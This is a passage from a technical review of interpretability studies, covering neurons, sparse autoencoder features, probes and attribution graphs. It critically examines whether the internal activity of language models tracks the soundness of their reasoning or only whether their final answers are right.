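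To find value neurons, the researchers trained a small network to predict success from the running vector at one layer. They didn't compare every prediction with the final result. Instead, they trained each prediction to match the next one, and only the last to match the outcome. With *V*(*s*ₜ) as the prediction after token *t*, training reduces the squares of

*δ*ₜ = *γV*(*s*ₜ) − *V*(*s*ₜ₋₁), and at the end *r* − *V*(*s*_T),

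where *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *γ* is 0.99999. They then ranked the numbers in the running vector by the total size of the weights that the small network gave them. Keeping only the top 1% hardly reduced its accuracy, so a few numbers carry most of the information it uses.

The main test measured the neurons' prediction at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, so every chain for a question got the same prediction. The test therefore measures how well the neurons predict which questions the model will get right. It can't distinguish a good chain from a bad one for the same question.

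On that task, value neurons had an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions, compared with 0.62 for question length. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length did better on both sets. The researchers also report the value neurons' results at whichever degree of pruning worked best, which favors the neurons.

On another set of problems, the AUROC mostly rose above 0.8 at the end of the response. By then the model has written its answer, so the neurons' activity might reflect how confident the model is in that answer or how hard the question was. Xu and colleagues didn't compare sound chains with flawed chains that also reached the right answer.

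The positions of these neurons are fairly stable. The researchers compared the top 1% of neurons in a base model with the top 1% in a version trained further by reinforcement learning. The overlap (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set) was 0.28, while random sets would average 0.005. So the base model seems to have had much of this information before the extra training.

### "Dopamine" neurons and guided search

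Dopamine neurons come closer to measuring the quality of individual steps. Xu and colleagues estimated the rollout value before and after each paragraph of a chain, and trained a second small network to predict the change. If the value falls from 0.75 to 0.25, for example, the target is about −0.5. They trained and tested the network only on paragraphs where the value changed by more than 0.3.

In the paper's illustrations, the activation of one such neuron peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes an error. Across all layers of one model, though, the average rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was only 0.28 for paragraphs with large changes, which should be the easiest to rank.

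Like any rollout value, the label may also give an illegal step a target of about 0 if the step still leads to the right answer. The network would then not learn that the step is wrong. It would even learn to reward the step if the step kept the model from using a worse method.

The researchers used the network's predictions to guide a search. The model wrote four candidates for the next paragraph, the network scored them, and the model continued from the highest-scoring one. On MATH-500, accuracy averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 61.3% for greedy decoding. But choosing among the four at random gave 66.1%, so the predictions added about 6 points.

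That is still a substantial gain, larger than that of any other scoring method in the comparison. A network trained on MATH-500 also raised accuracy on GSM8K from 90.7% with random choice to 94.4%. However, the researchers used the layer that worked best. They also scored only the final answers, so the search may have favored sound steps, or steps from which the model happened to be good at reaching the answer.

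### What happens when researchers remove neurons

Removing neurons has larger effects than amplifying them. Tang and colleagues set their selected neurons to zero in Llama 3.2 3B and described the result on mathematics as "catastrophic failure". Zeroing the same number of random neurons did relatively little harm. They don't report whether the model could still do other tasks, so the selected neurons may be needed for writing any coherent text. Most of the selected neurons are in the middle and later layers, with the largest number in the last layer, where they directly influence the choice of the next word.

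Xu and colleagues used more controls. They zeroed the top 1% of value neurons in one layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which normally solves 75.2% of MATH-500. Accuracy fell to an average of 20.3%, ranging from 1.2% to 37.0% depending on the layer. Zeroing random neurons instead left the average at 74.6%. Zeroing neurons that the same method had chosen for predicting the next token left it at 76.4%, so the damage doesn't come from the selection method alone.

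They also tested whether removal harmed reasoning more than recall, using the layer where it had done the least damage.

| Test | Type | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

This shows the model can still recall facts without these neurons. But recalling a fact usually takes a few words, while solving a competition problem takes hundreds. If removing the neurons makes every token slightly less reliable, the errors will build up over a long solution but hardly affect a short answer. Having the model copy or translate a long passage would test this, because that takes many tokens but little reasoning.

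Xu and colleagues call these results preliminary. They say that a new sample of chains might lead to different neurons, and that some of the selected neurons may simply have unusually large activations. They partly checked the second possibility by zeroing neurons known for very large activations, which left accuracy at 76.0%. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication, but don't give its results.

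The kind of disturbance also matters. When Rai and Yao added random noise to their 113 arithmetic neurons, Llama2-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 16.83% to 4.54%. Noise in random neurons lowered it to 11.37%. In the newer Llama3-8B, a little noise in 10 to 20 random neurons cut accuracy from 45.23% to less than 2%. In a model this fragile, a large drop is weak evidence of what the chosen neurons do.

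A weaker intervention, which reduces the neurons' activations only until accuracy begins to fall, could be more informative. People could then grade the chains that still reach right answers. If more of those chains were flawed than before, and weakening random neurons by the same amount didn't have this effect, the targeted neurons would contribute to sound reasoning as well as to right answers.

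## Do sparse autoencoder features track reasoning quality?

Sparse autoencoder features are usually easier to interpret than single neurons. By changing these features, researchers have made models start reasoning, switch strategy and sometimes answer more questions correctly. But they didn't choose the features by comparing sound chains of thought with flawed ones, and many of the supposed reasoning features activate on a few words.

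### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns a running vector *x* into a longer list of feature activations, *z*. The decoder uses that list to build *x̂*, an approximation of the original vector:

*z* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *c*₁), *x̂* = *W*₂*z* + *c*₂.

Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the offsets *c*, and ReLU replaces negative values with 0. Each feature has its own direction, a column of *W*₂, and the decoder adds up these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, for example, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) split vectors of 4,096 numbers into 65,536 features and let only 50 be active at once.

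Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, give the standard loss as

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ |*z*ᵢ|.

The first term penalizes errors in the approximation, and the second penalizes activity, so a larger *λ* leaves fewer features active. Suppose *λ* is 0.2 and one feature's direction is at right angles to all the others. If the vector's component along that direction is 1.0, the loss for that feature is (1 − *z*)² + 0.2*z*, which is lowest at *z* = 0.9, so the penalty shrinks the activation by *λ*/2. If the component is 0.08, the loss is lowest at *z* = 0 and the feature stays off.

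Top-K autoencoders avoid the shrinkage by keeping the *K* largest feature activations and setting the rest to zero, so their loss needs only the first term. Neither version uses labels, so a feature for soundness would emerge only if it helped to reconstruct the model's activations using few active features.

### Picking "reasoning features"

With tens of thousands of features to choose from, researchers usually make a shortlist by comparing two kinds of text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, took 1,000 excerpts from chains of thought and 1,000 from ordinary web text, each up to 64 tokens long. They recorded each feature's highest activation in each excerpt and calculated

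*d* = (mean in reasoning text − mean in other text)/(pooled standard deviation).

A feature that averages 6 on reasoning text and 2 on web text, with a standard deviation of 5, has a *d* of (6 − 2) / 5 = 0.8. The 100 features with the highest *d* were kept.

Other groups make different comparisons. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same questions with a chain-of-thought prompt and with a direct-answer prompt, then compared the features at the first token it wrote. In *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 write each solution once as a verbal explanation and once as symbolic working. They kept the features whose activity differed most between the two versions, expecting this to exclude features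 for things like commas, which would be about equally active in both.

None of these contrasts separates good reasoning from bad. A chain that simplifies 16/64 by striking out the sixes counts as reasoning text, and so does one that divides the numerator and denominator by 16. By contrast, Tang and colleagues found their neurons by comparing good chains with bad ones, and researchers who verify single steps with features from transcoders, a kind of network related to sparse autoencoders, start from steps labeled right or wrong.

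The shortlists also depend heavily on the text used to make them. Ma and colleagues made one shortlist from chains of thought on mathematics and another from chains on general questions. For the same Gemma model and layer, only 11 to 32 of the 100 features appeared on both.

### Steering toward right answers and other strategies

Li and colleagues steered three models along the direction of a single feature. Accuracy rose in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test. The largest gain, from 78.6% to 83.4%, was for a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and the answers that had been shortest became longer.

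The researchers searched for the best features and settings on the same 300 GSM8K questions they used to report accuracy, so the 3-point gain (nine questions) is probably somewhat too high. They also built a steering direction straight from the activations, without an autoencoder. On the same Llama model, it scored from 0.4 points lower to 3 points higher than the autoencoder feature, so the gains don't seem to require isolating a single feature.

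Fang and colleagues wanted to control which strategy a model uses, such as backtracking or checking a result by another method. They collected keywords for each of five strategies and kept the features that most increased the probability of those keywords, which removed over 99% of the candidates. They then steered the model with each remaining feature on 50 past competition problems and had GPT-4o judge whether the resulting text showed the strategy more clearly.

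On new AIME problems, steering with the best features produced the intended strategy in 76% of cases, compared with 62% for steering with a direction taken from labeled examples and 41% for making the keywords more probable. In one example, boosting the keywords made the model write "another" but continue testing values as before, while steering made it look for a new approach.

The researchers conclude that the features represent more than keywords. But in the main experiments they steered the last layer, after which the network only rescales the vector and converts it into token scores. Steering there raises the scores of some tokens and lowers others in nearly the same way at every step. It could beat the keyword method because it changes the scores of the whole vocabulary, and each new word affects what the model writes next. This explanation may not cover every case, because steering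 also worked in earlier layers of one model, where the network has more processing left to do.

They also used the features to correct mistakes, by adding "wait" to responses with wrong answers and steering the reasoning that followed. This corrected an average of 7 percentage points more of the wrong answers than adding "wait" alone. They call this an accuracy improvement, but if a model starts out 80% right, correcting another 7% of its wrong answers adds only 1.4 points to its overall accuracy. They also didn't test responses that were already right, some of which the same treatment might make wrong.

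### Switching reasoning on

He et al. report a much larger effect from a single feature. They told Llama-3.1-8B to answer GSM8K questions without explanation and activated feature 8629 only while the model wrote its first token.

| Condition | Right answers | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 24.5% | 17 |
| Direct answer, random features activated | 26.1% | 29 |
| Direct answer, feature 8629 activated | 73.3% | 83 |
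| Chain-of-thought prompt | 79.3% | 234 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt, feature 8629 activated | 84.1% | 227 |

In their example, the most probable first token changed from a dollar sign to "Let", the start of a worked explanation. The result is strong evidence that the feature can start step-by-step reasoning, but it doesn't show that the steps are better than those the model writes when asked for them. Activating the feature made no real difference on GPQA, where the chain-of-thought prompt itself lowered accuracy.

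In the opposite test, the researchers suppressed 25 features in Qwen3-4B while it reasoned. GSM8K accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, although the responses stayed long, averaging 479 tokens. The features might therefore contribute to the reasoning itself, but the researchers used random features as a control only when activating features, not when suppressing them. The model's chains on GPQA averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of 12, which suggests a limit near 512. If GSM8K had the same limit, some responses in the suppression test may have been cut off before giving an answer.

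In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025) gave GSM8K problems to two Pythia models, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. They copied a small set of feature activations from a run with a chain-of-thought prompt into a run without one. This made the right answer more probable in the larger model but had no reliable effect in the smaller one. The useful information was also spread across many features rather than confined to the top few. The experiment measured the probability of the right answer, not the quality of the reasoning, and Wei and colleagues had found that far larger models still write illogical chains.

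Cheng and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in its normal thinking mode with the same model forced to leave its reasoning section empty. In thinking mode, one feature, 4416, produced 82 of the 100 strongest activations on easy problems and all 100 on hard ones. It responded to intermediate calculations and to phrases such as "Wait, let's see". With thinking disabled, the leading feature's share rose from 37 on easy problems to 100 on hard ones, and it responded mostly to mathematical formatting. The researchers infer that thinking uses a stable set of features, while direct answering uses different features as problems get harder. But they trained a separate autoencoder for each mode, on different text and with different settings, so differences between the autoencoders may explain some of the contrast.

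They then suppressed the three most active thinking features one at a time. Suppressing feature 28634 made the output more than five times as long and much more repetitive, and the model never put a final answer in the required box. They conclude that reasoning may depend on a fragile balance among a few features. But suppressing the most active features also removes a large part of the running vector, which could disrupt almost anything the model writes. The measures cover only format, length and wording, so they can't show whether the remaining reasoning was sound.

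### Inserting a few words

Ma and colleagues set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. It must be much more active on reasoning than on other text. It must stay inactive when other text merely contains words common in reasoning, such as "therefore". It must also respond about equally to paraphrases that keep the logic but change the style.

The shortlisted features already met the first criterion to some degree. To test the second, the researchers found the tokens that activated each feature most strongly in chains of thought and inserted them into web text using eight methods. In one, they put three of these tokens at the start of a 64-token excerpt. In others, they scattered the tokens or inserted short phrases. They compared 500 altered excerpts with 500 unaltered ones, again using *d*, and classified each feature by the method that had the largest effect.

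The paper reports on 22 configurations, most of them combinations of a model, a layer and a set of chains. The 14 main ones use two Gemma 3 models and the Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. In those 14, 45% to 90% of the candidates became more active after the insertion, counting effects as small as *d* = 0.2. The paper emphasizes this range, but across all 22 configurations it is 43% to 96%. The table combines the configurations that used the standard shortlist.

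| Models | Large effect (*d* ≥ 0.8) | Medium (0.5–0.8) | Small (0.2–0.5) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main configurations | 43.9% | 11.9% | 18.2% | 26.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.5% | 17.5% | 26.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.7% | 6.2% | 31.5% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% | 50.5% |

The small effects are unlikely to be noise, since *d* has a standard error of about 0.06 with 500 excerpts in each group. But a small effect isn't enough to call a feature a simple word detector. In the two Gemma 2 models, few candidate features depended strongly on the inserted words.

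The average activation can match that of real reasoning even when the typical excerpt's activation does not. In one layer of Gemma-3-12B, the insertion raised the average from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for reasoning text.

### Counterexamples and paraphrases

The researchers then tested up to 20 of the remaining features in each configuration. They showed Gemini 3 Pro the text that activated a feature and had it guess what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote non-reasoning text that might activate the feature, and paraphrased the original reasoning in ways that might not. Non-reasoning text counted as a false alarm if it activated the feature at more than half the highest value on the original reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted as a miss if its activation stayed below 5% of that value. The search stopped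 after three false alarms and three misses, or after ten rounds.

None of the 248 features in the main experiments or the 126 in the additional ones passed. One feature was active on a chain of thought with first-person planning for a subtraction problem about stickers, including words such as "initially" and "I need". It was also active on a text about stocking a break room "effectively", but not on Gemini's explanation of the sticker problem without the first-person planning. It seems to respond to a way of talking about a task, whatever the task is.

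Some of the counterexamples are debatable. Directions that tell hikers what they first need to do and what they must do next are a plan, and planning is arguably a kind of reasoning. A few of the paraphrases also seem to lose content. One original excerpt contains a two-step multiplication of 63 by 400, while its apparent paraphrase contains only the remark that powers of ten make such multiplication simpler. A real reasoning feature could be less active on that paraphrase.

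Ma and colleagues also amplified the top three features in one layer of Gemma-3-12B, testing a single strength. No feature improved accuracy on AIME or GPQA, and one lowered GPQA accuracy from 37.9% to 13.6%. The abstract describes the changes as minimal, but amplifying that feature clearly affected the output.

### Why sparsity may favor cue words

The paper gives a mathematical reason to expect such features. It represents the activation for a piece of reasoning as

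*h* = *av*₁ + *bg*.

The direction *v*₁ represents a cue that recurs in reasoning text, such as "wait". The random vector *g* represents everything that varies between chains. It is spread evenly over *k* − 1 other directions, so *bg* has an average squared length of *b*². The autoencoder has a feature that exactly matches each direction, so only the sparsity penalty can cause a loss.

The theorem limits how much of the varying part survives. Its average squared length after encoding is at most

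*b*² × √(2/π) × *e*^(−*u*²/2)/*u*, where *u* = (*λ*/*b*) × √(*k* − 1)/2.

The table uses a penalty ratio *λ*/*b* of 0.2. The exact values come from a formula in the proof.

| Varying dimensions (*k* − 1) | *u* | Upper bound | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.484*b*² | 0.151*b*² |
| 400 | 2 | 0.054*b*² | 0.012*b*² |
| 900 | 3 | 0.003*b*² | 0.0004*b*² |

The loss happens because the same variation is divided among more directions. The penalty turns off any feature whose component is smaller than 0.1*b*. With 100 directions, a typical component is 0.1*b*, so about 32% of the features stay on. With 900, a typical component is 0.033*b*, and only about 0.3% stay on. The cue's strength is all in one direction, so its loss doesn't depend on how many other directions there are. If *a* = *b*, the penalty shrinks the cue's component from *b* to 0.9*b*, which leaves 81% of its squared length.

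A similar result holds for Top-K autoencoders. With *K* = 20 and 900 varying dimensions, at most 38% of the varying part survives.

This theory explains how an autoencoder can keep the cue and lose the variation, but it doesn't rule out a feature for sound reasoning. Ma and colleagues assume that the varying part averages to zero, which excludes any stable direction that sound chains might share. If such a direction existed, the autoencoder would keep it as easily as the cue. They present the theory as motivation for their experiments and say that it doesn't fully describe how autoencoders train.

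### Are the criteria too strict?

A detector can be useful even if it makes some mistakes, but the search for counterexamples allows few. Gemini could try up to 50 times to produce each kind of failure. Even if it chose all 50 texts at random, a feature that responded wrongly to 10% of texts would have an 89% chance of producing at least three false alarms.

In practice, most features failed much more clearly. The paper reports how many rounds the search took for 153 of them, and 75% of those searches ended within two rounds. In those searches, at least three of at most ten attempts must have succeeded for each kind of failure. That is a high error rate, although Gemini was looking for weaknesses rather than sampling ordinary text.

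The criteria also require one feature to represent reasoning in general. Deduction, planning and backtracking may involve different features, and a model could represent any of them through a combination of features that can't be detected from any one of them alone. The researchers acknowledge this and don't rule out features that respond both to a cue and to some aspect of reasoning. Running the same tests on a feature planted in an artificial model, where its meaning is known, would show whether a genuine reasoning feature can pass.

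However, a feature that met all three criteria would be active on any reasoning, including flawed reasoning. A feature that tracked soundness should be less active on flawed chains, so it might even fail the first criterion if the reasoning texts included many of them. The 64-token excerpts also make soundness hard to judge, because a long chain's conclusion can depend on a step thousands of tokens earlier. These results are a good reason to distrust the label "reasoning feature", but they don't show whether any feature tracks soundness.

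### Feature 8629 and right answers

He and colleagues examined whether their feature (8629) is related to wording and to the quality of reasoning. In one test, they told Llama-3.1-8B to restate the question using words such as "First" and "Therefore", but not to calculate anything. The feature was less active than when the model answered directly, so those words alone don't seem to activate it. A restatement that begins with "Let" would also be worth testing, since activating the feature makes "Let" the likely first word.

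They then recorded the feature's highest activation in the first 20 tokens of responses to 200 GSM8K questions.

| Comparison | Average activation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompt vs. direct answer | 0.10 vs. 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Right vs. wrong, chain-of-thought prompt | 0.10 vs. 0.12 | −0.02 |
| Right vs. wrong, direct answer | 0.00 vs. 0.02 | −0.06 |

The paper concludes that the feature indicates entry into a reasoning mode, not the quality of the reasoning. It calls the link with this mode strong, but a correlation of 0.14 accounts for only 2% of the variation. With the chain-of-thought prompt, the feature's activation averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.41, which suggests that it was inactive in most of those responses. The model can evidently reason without the feature, although activating it strongly is enough to make the model start reasoning.

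This test used answer correctness as the measure of quality. The researchers didn't grade the reasoning steps, so the result gives only some indirect evidence about whether the feature tracks soundness. A feature that closely tracked soundness would normally correlate with correctness too, but the correlation across 200 responses was −0.02, with a 95% interval from about −0.16 to 0.12. This makes a close link with soundness unlikely, though a weak one is still possible.

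Grading the same responses probably wouldn't settle the question. If flaws were as common as *ProcessBench* found on GSM8K, only five or six of the roughly 159 chains with right answers would be flawed.

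## Can internal activity show where a chain goes wrong?

Single neurons and features may be too small to reveal a mistake, so researchers have also trained classifiers on whole activation vectors, on how those vectors change as the model writes, and on maps of which features influence a step. These methods can predict wrong answers fairly well, but finding the step that caused the failure has been much harder.

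### Predictions from the first few tokens

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) tested how early a probe can predict whether the final answer will be right. The probe used last-layer activations from Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B as they worked on 750 easy and 750 hard problems from MATH. After four tokens of reasoning, its average AUROC was 0.84.

Much of this could come from problem difficulty. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so predicting success on every easy problem and failure on every hard one would give an AUROC of 0.77 without using activations. The probe scored 0.77 on the easy problems alone and 0.72 on the hard ones alone. It therefore picked up some information beyond the easy/hard split, but this could still be difficulty, which also varies within each group. The model wrote only one chain per problem,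 so David couldn't check whether the probe would rank a correct chain above an incorrect one for the same problem.

The responses also had a limit of 512 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. In the sample, 566 chains reached that length, and Qwen3-8B gave about 621 wrong answers. Many of the wrong answers may be chains that were cut off by the limit, in which case the probe was partly predicting length. David compared the probe with a baseline that used token probabilities and length, which reached at most 0.59 after eight tokens. But the baseline used the length of the prefix, which is the same for every chain at a given point, rather than the length of the finished chain.

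Even a perfect early prediction of success wouldn't show that the model will reason well. After four tokens, the chain contains almost no reasoning to assess, but the activations already carry information about the question. A model that has memorized the answer will probably give it even if its steps are flawed, and a probe that detects the memorization would still predict success. Dong and colleagues' classifier did about as well using the prompt alone.

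### Differences near the end of a chain

*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that, on GSM8K, activations from early in the chain predicted whether the final answer would be correct much less well than activations from the end. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct begin each step with a marker such as "Step 2:" and recorded the activations just before each marker. Features from the first two steps had an average AUROC of 0.63. Features from the end of the chain averaged 0.83 across layers and reached 0.87 in the best layer.

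This result may differ from David's because of the questions. GSM8K contains only school-level problems, while David deliberately mixed easy problems with hard ones, which makes early prediction easier.

The distance between activation vectors also differed for right and wrong answers only late in the chain. Between the first two steps, it averaged 170 for both. Between the last step and the answer marker, it averaged 115 for right answers and 102 for wrong ones. By that point, the chain will usually have stated the final number, so the activations may reflect the model's confidence in that number.

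Chain length doesn't explain the result. The number of steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.85 for the activations (averaged over three runs), and balancing the lengths of right and wrong chains hardly changed the activations' score. Token probabilities and related measures gave 0.77. But the researchers again had only one chain per question, so they didn't control for difficulty.

The predictor worked less well on other tasks, with an AUROC of 0.73 on MATH-500 and 0.64 on MMLU. The AUROC was even lower, at 0.60, when the model answered GSM8K questions but was not required to use the step markers. Since the type of question had not changed, the predictor must depend heavily on the format of the chain.

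Sun and colleagues also used the predictor to decide when to intervene. It flagged about 12% of the chains as likely to fail but didn't show what to fix in them. The researchers prompted the model to write another step in each flagged chain. This corrected 26 of the 90 wrong answers among them but made 14 right answers wrong, for a net gain of 12 answers out of 1,319.

### Movement across tokens and layers

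A chain's activations change from one token to the next and from one layer to the next. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, combine the two kinds of change into a score called StALT, which needs no training. If *h*ₜ,ₗ is the activation vector at token *t* and layer *l*, the score is the average over tokens of

Σ *w*ₜ,ₗ × ‖*h*ₜ,ₗ − *h*ₜ₋₁,ₗ‖,

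where the sum is over layers. The weight *w*ₜ,ₗ is larger in layers that change the vector more, and is proportional to exp(‖*h*ₜ,ₗ − *h*ₜ,ₗ₋₁‖). Suppose a network has two layers, which change the vector by 2 and 1. Their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the vectors in those layers differ from the previous token's by 10 and 4, the token's score is 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × 4 ≈ 8.4.

Right answers tended to have higher scores, especially in reasoning models. The table compares the AUROC of StALT with that of preferring shorter responses.

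| Model | MATH-500, StALT | MATH-500, length | GSM8K, StALT | GSM8K, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

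StALT did better than length in only three of the 14 comparisons. Among responses of similar length, it still predicted which of Qwen3-4B's answers on MATH-500 were right, so it measures something besides length. That could still be the difficulty of the question, which can vary widely among responses of similar length.

In another experiment, Furuya and Tanimura put part or all of a worked solution in Qwen3-4B's prompt. As they supplied more of it, StALT fell among both right and wrong answers. The score therefore depends on something besides correctness, perhaps how much work the model still has to do. They didn't grade whether that work was sound, which is a separate question.

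### How Circuit-based Reasoning Verification works

Predictors of the final answer can't be used to identify which step is wrong. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a classifier on labels for single steps. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), is based on how features influence one another while the model writes a step.

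They began by replacing the feed-forward layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders. A sparse autoencoder reproduces the vector it receives, but a transcoder takes the input of a feed-forward layer, *x*, and predicts that layer's output:

transcoder(*x*) ≈ feed-forward(*x*).

Only a few features are active at once, as in a Top-K autoencoder. The model's computation now passes through these features, so researchers can trace their effects. But the substitution isn't exact, and the results describe the modified model.

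For each step, the researchers then built an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the possible output tokens. Its arrows show how strongly one node influences another. An algorithm starts from the output and follows the strongest influences backward. For the step "64 ÷ 16 = 4", the graph might connect the tokens "64" and "16" to a feature for division, and that feature to the output "4".

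These graphs differ in size, so the researchers kept the parts responsible for most of the influence on the output (80%, for example) and summarized them in a fixed-length list of numbers. The list includes the probability of the output token, how many features are active, how strong they are, which layers they are in and how densely they are connected. A classifier made of many small decision trees uses the list to predict whether the step is right.

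A program and an LLM judge both labeled the Boolean and arithmetic problems, and the researchers kept only the labels on which the two agreed. After each step, the model wrote out what remained of the expression, and the program checked that it still had the original value. This check detects calculation errors but not every invalid step. For example, it would accept striking out the sixes in 16/64, which leaves the value unchanged. If the judge rejected that step, it would be dropped from the data. For GSM8K, the judge alone supplied the labels, and some were reviewed by hand.

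### What CRV detected

The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong steps.

| Method | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRV, trained on the same task | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| CRV, trained on Boolean steps | | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| CRV, trained on arithmetic steps | 0.62 | | 0.57 |
| CRV, trained on GSM8K steps | 0.46 | 0.55 | |
| Linear probe on average activations | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
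| Best baseline of any kind | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

CRV beat every baseline when trained and tested on the same task. On arithmetic, it beat them at each of three difficulty levels (expressions with 5, 7 or 10 operators), so the complexity of the expression doesn't explain its advantage.

CRV has an advantage in the comparison because it learns from labeled steps and most of the baselines don't. The linear probe also learns from them, but it uses a simpler classifier and averages the activations over the whole step. The connections in the graph may also matter less than the method's name suggests. Leaving out the measures of how the nodes are connected lowered the arithmetic AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.91, while leaving out the measures of each feature's activation and influence lowered it to 0.88. Training the same kind of classifier on the feature activations alone would show how much the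 graph adds.

CRV would also raise many false alarms. Only about 0.2% of the Boolean steps were wrong, or 20 in 10,000. To catch 19 of those 20, it would have to flag about 7,900 correct steps as well.

When the researchers trained CRV on one task and tested it on another, it beat the best baseline in only one of six cases. An AUROC below 0.5, such as 0.44, means the classifier tended to give correct steps higher error scores than wrong ones. The researchers conclude that errors in different domains leave different patterns in the graph. That seems right, but it also means CRV didn't find a general sign of flawed reasoning. The patterns may reflect which steps are hard in each task rather than what makes a step wrong.

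A label for each step reflects the soundness of the reasoning more closely than a label for the final answer. But in a short calculation without self-correction, a wrong step will usually make the answer wrong. Zhao and colleagues didn't test separately whether CRV finds wrong steps in chains that reach the right answer.

### Turning off a multiplication feature

The researchers also used CRV to correct a mistake. The model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7, getting 105. CRV flagged the multiplication. In the graph for that step, they found a highly active feature in the last layer, number 91814, associated with multiplication.

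They ran the model again up to the mistake and set this feature to zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and 7 × 21 = 147, which is correct.

This shows that the feature contributed to the choice of operation in this example, but the feature doesn't detect errors. The model should multiply one step later, when the same feature would presumably be useful. The researchers knew which operation to suppress because they knew the model should have added. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. Two chosen examples can't show how often such corrections would work, and the researchers describe the study as exploratory.

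### When a chain can no longer recover

Long chains from reasoning models raise a different problem, because the model may correct a false step later. Subhnil and colleagues therefore looked for the point after which a chain could no longer be expected to reach the right answer. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems, and estimated the rollout value for about 60% of the steps in each wrong chain.

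At each step *t*, they took the highest rollout value from that point on:

*V*\*ₜ = max(*V*ₜ, *V*ₜ₊₁, …, *V*_T).

They considered a chain recoverable at step *t* if *V*\*ₜ was above 0.1. This gives three types of failure, shown here with made-up rollout values. Step 0 is the question itself.

| Type | Rollout values, steps 0 to 4 | *V*\*, steps 0 to 4 | Failing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | None, since it was never recoverable |
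| PIT | 0.5, 0, 0.625, 0, 0 | 0.625, 0.625, 0.625, 0, 0 | Step 3 |
| Near miss | 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 0.375, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.375, 0.25 | None, since it stayed recoverable |

In the PIT chain, the value falls to 0 at step 1 but rises again at step 2. Using the maximum prevents this temporary fall from counting as the failure. Capability gaps were the most common type for both models.

The failing step isn't necessarily false, because rollout values estimate the chance of reaching a correct final answer, not whether the step itself is correct. Each continuation also stopped after 4,096 tokens, about a quarter of the limit for the original chains, so some prefixes may seem bound to fail only because the model needed more tokens.

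### Searching for the failing step

The researchers trained probes with three kinds of label: whether the final answer was right, the rollout values, and the location of the failing step.

The probe trained on final answers predicted correctness fairly well, but it often missed chains that had become unrecoverable. For the larger model, it gave 81% of PIT chains at least a 50% chance of being correct, compared with 47% of near misses. The model may have been confident in a wrong answer in the PIT chains but unsure in the near misses. If so, the probe would be detecting the model's confidence more than faults in the reasoning.

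A probe trained on the rollout values of wrong chains produced the opposite order. In comparisons between a PIT chain and a near miss from the larger model, the probe trained on final answers scored the PIT chain higher 76% of the time, while the probe trained on rollout values did so 40% of the time. Both probes used activations from the same two layers, but they also differed in design, so the labels may not explain the whole reversal. Still, the result shows that these activations don't provide a single natural ranking of failures.

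To judge whether a probe could locate the failing step, the researchers compared it with a rule that always picks the step at a fixed fraction of the chain's length. A prediction counts as correct if it is within two steps of the failing step. Failing steps tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through the chain for the smaller model and 75% for the larger one.

| Model and probe | Probe | Length rule |
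|---|---|---|
| 4B, trained on the failing step | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| 8B, trained on rollout values | 42.9% | 50.3% |

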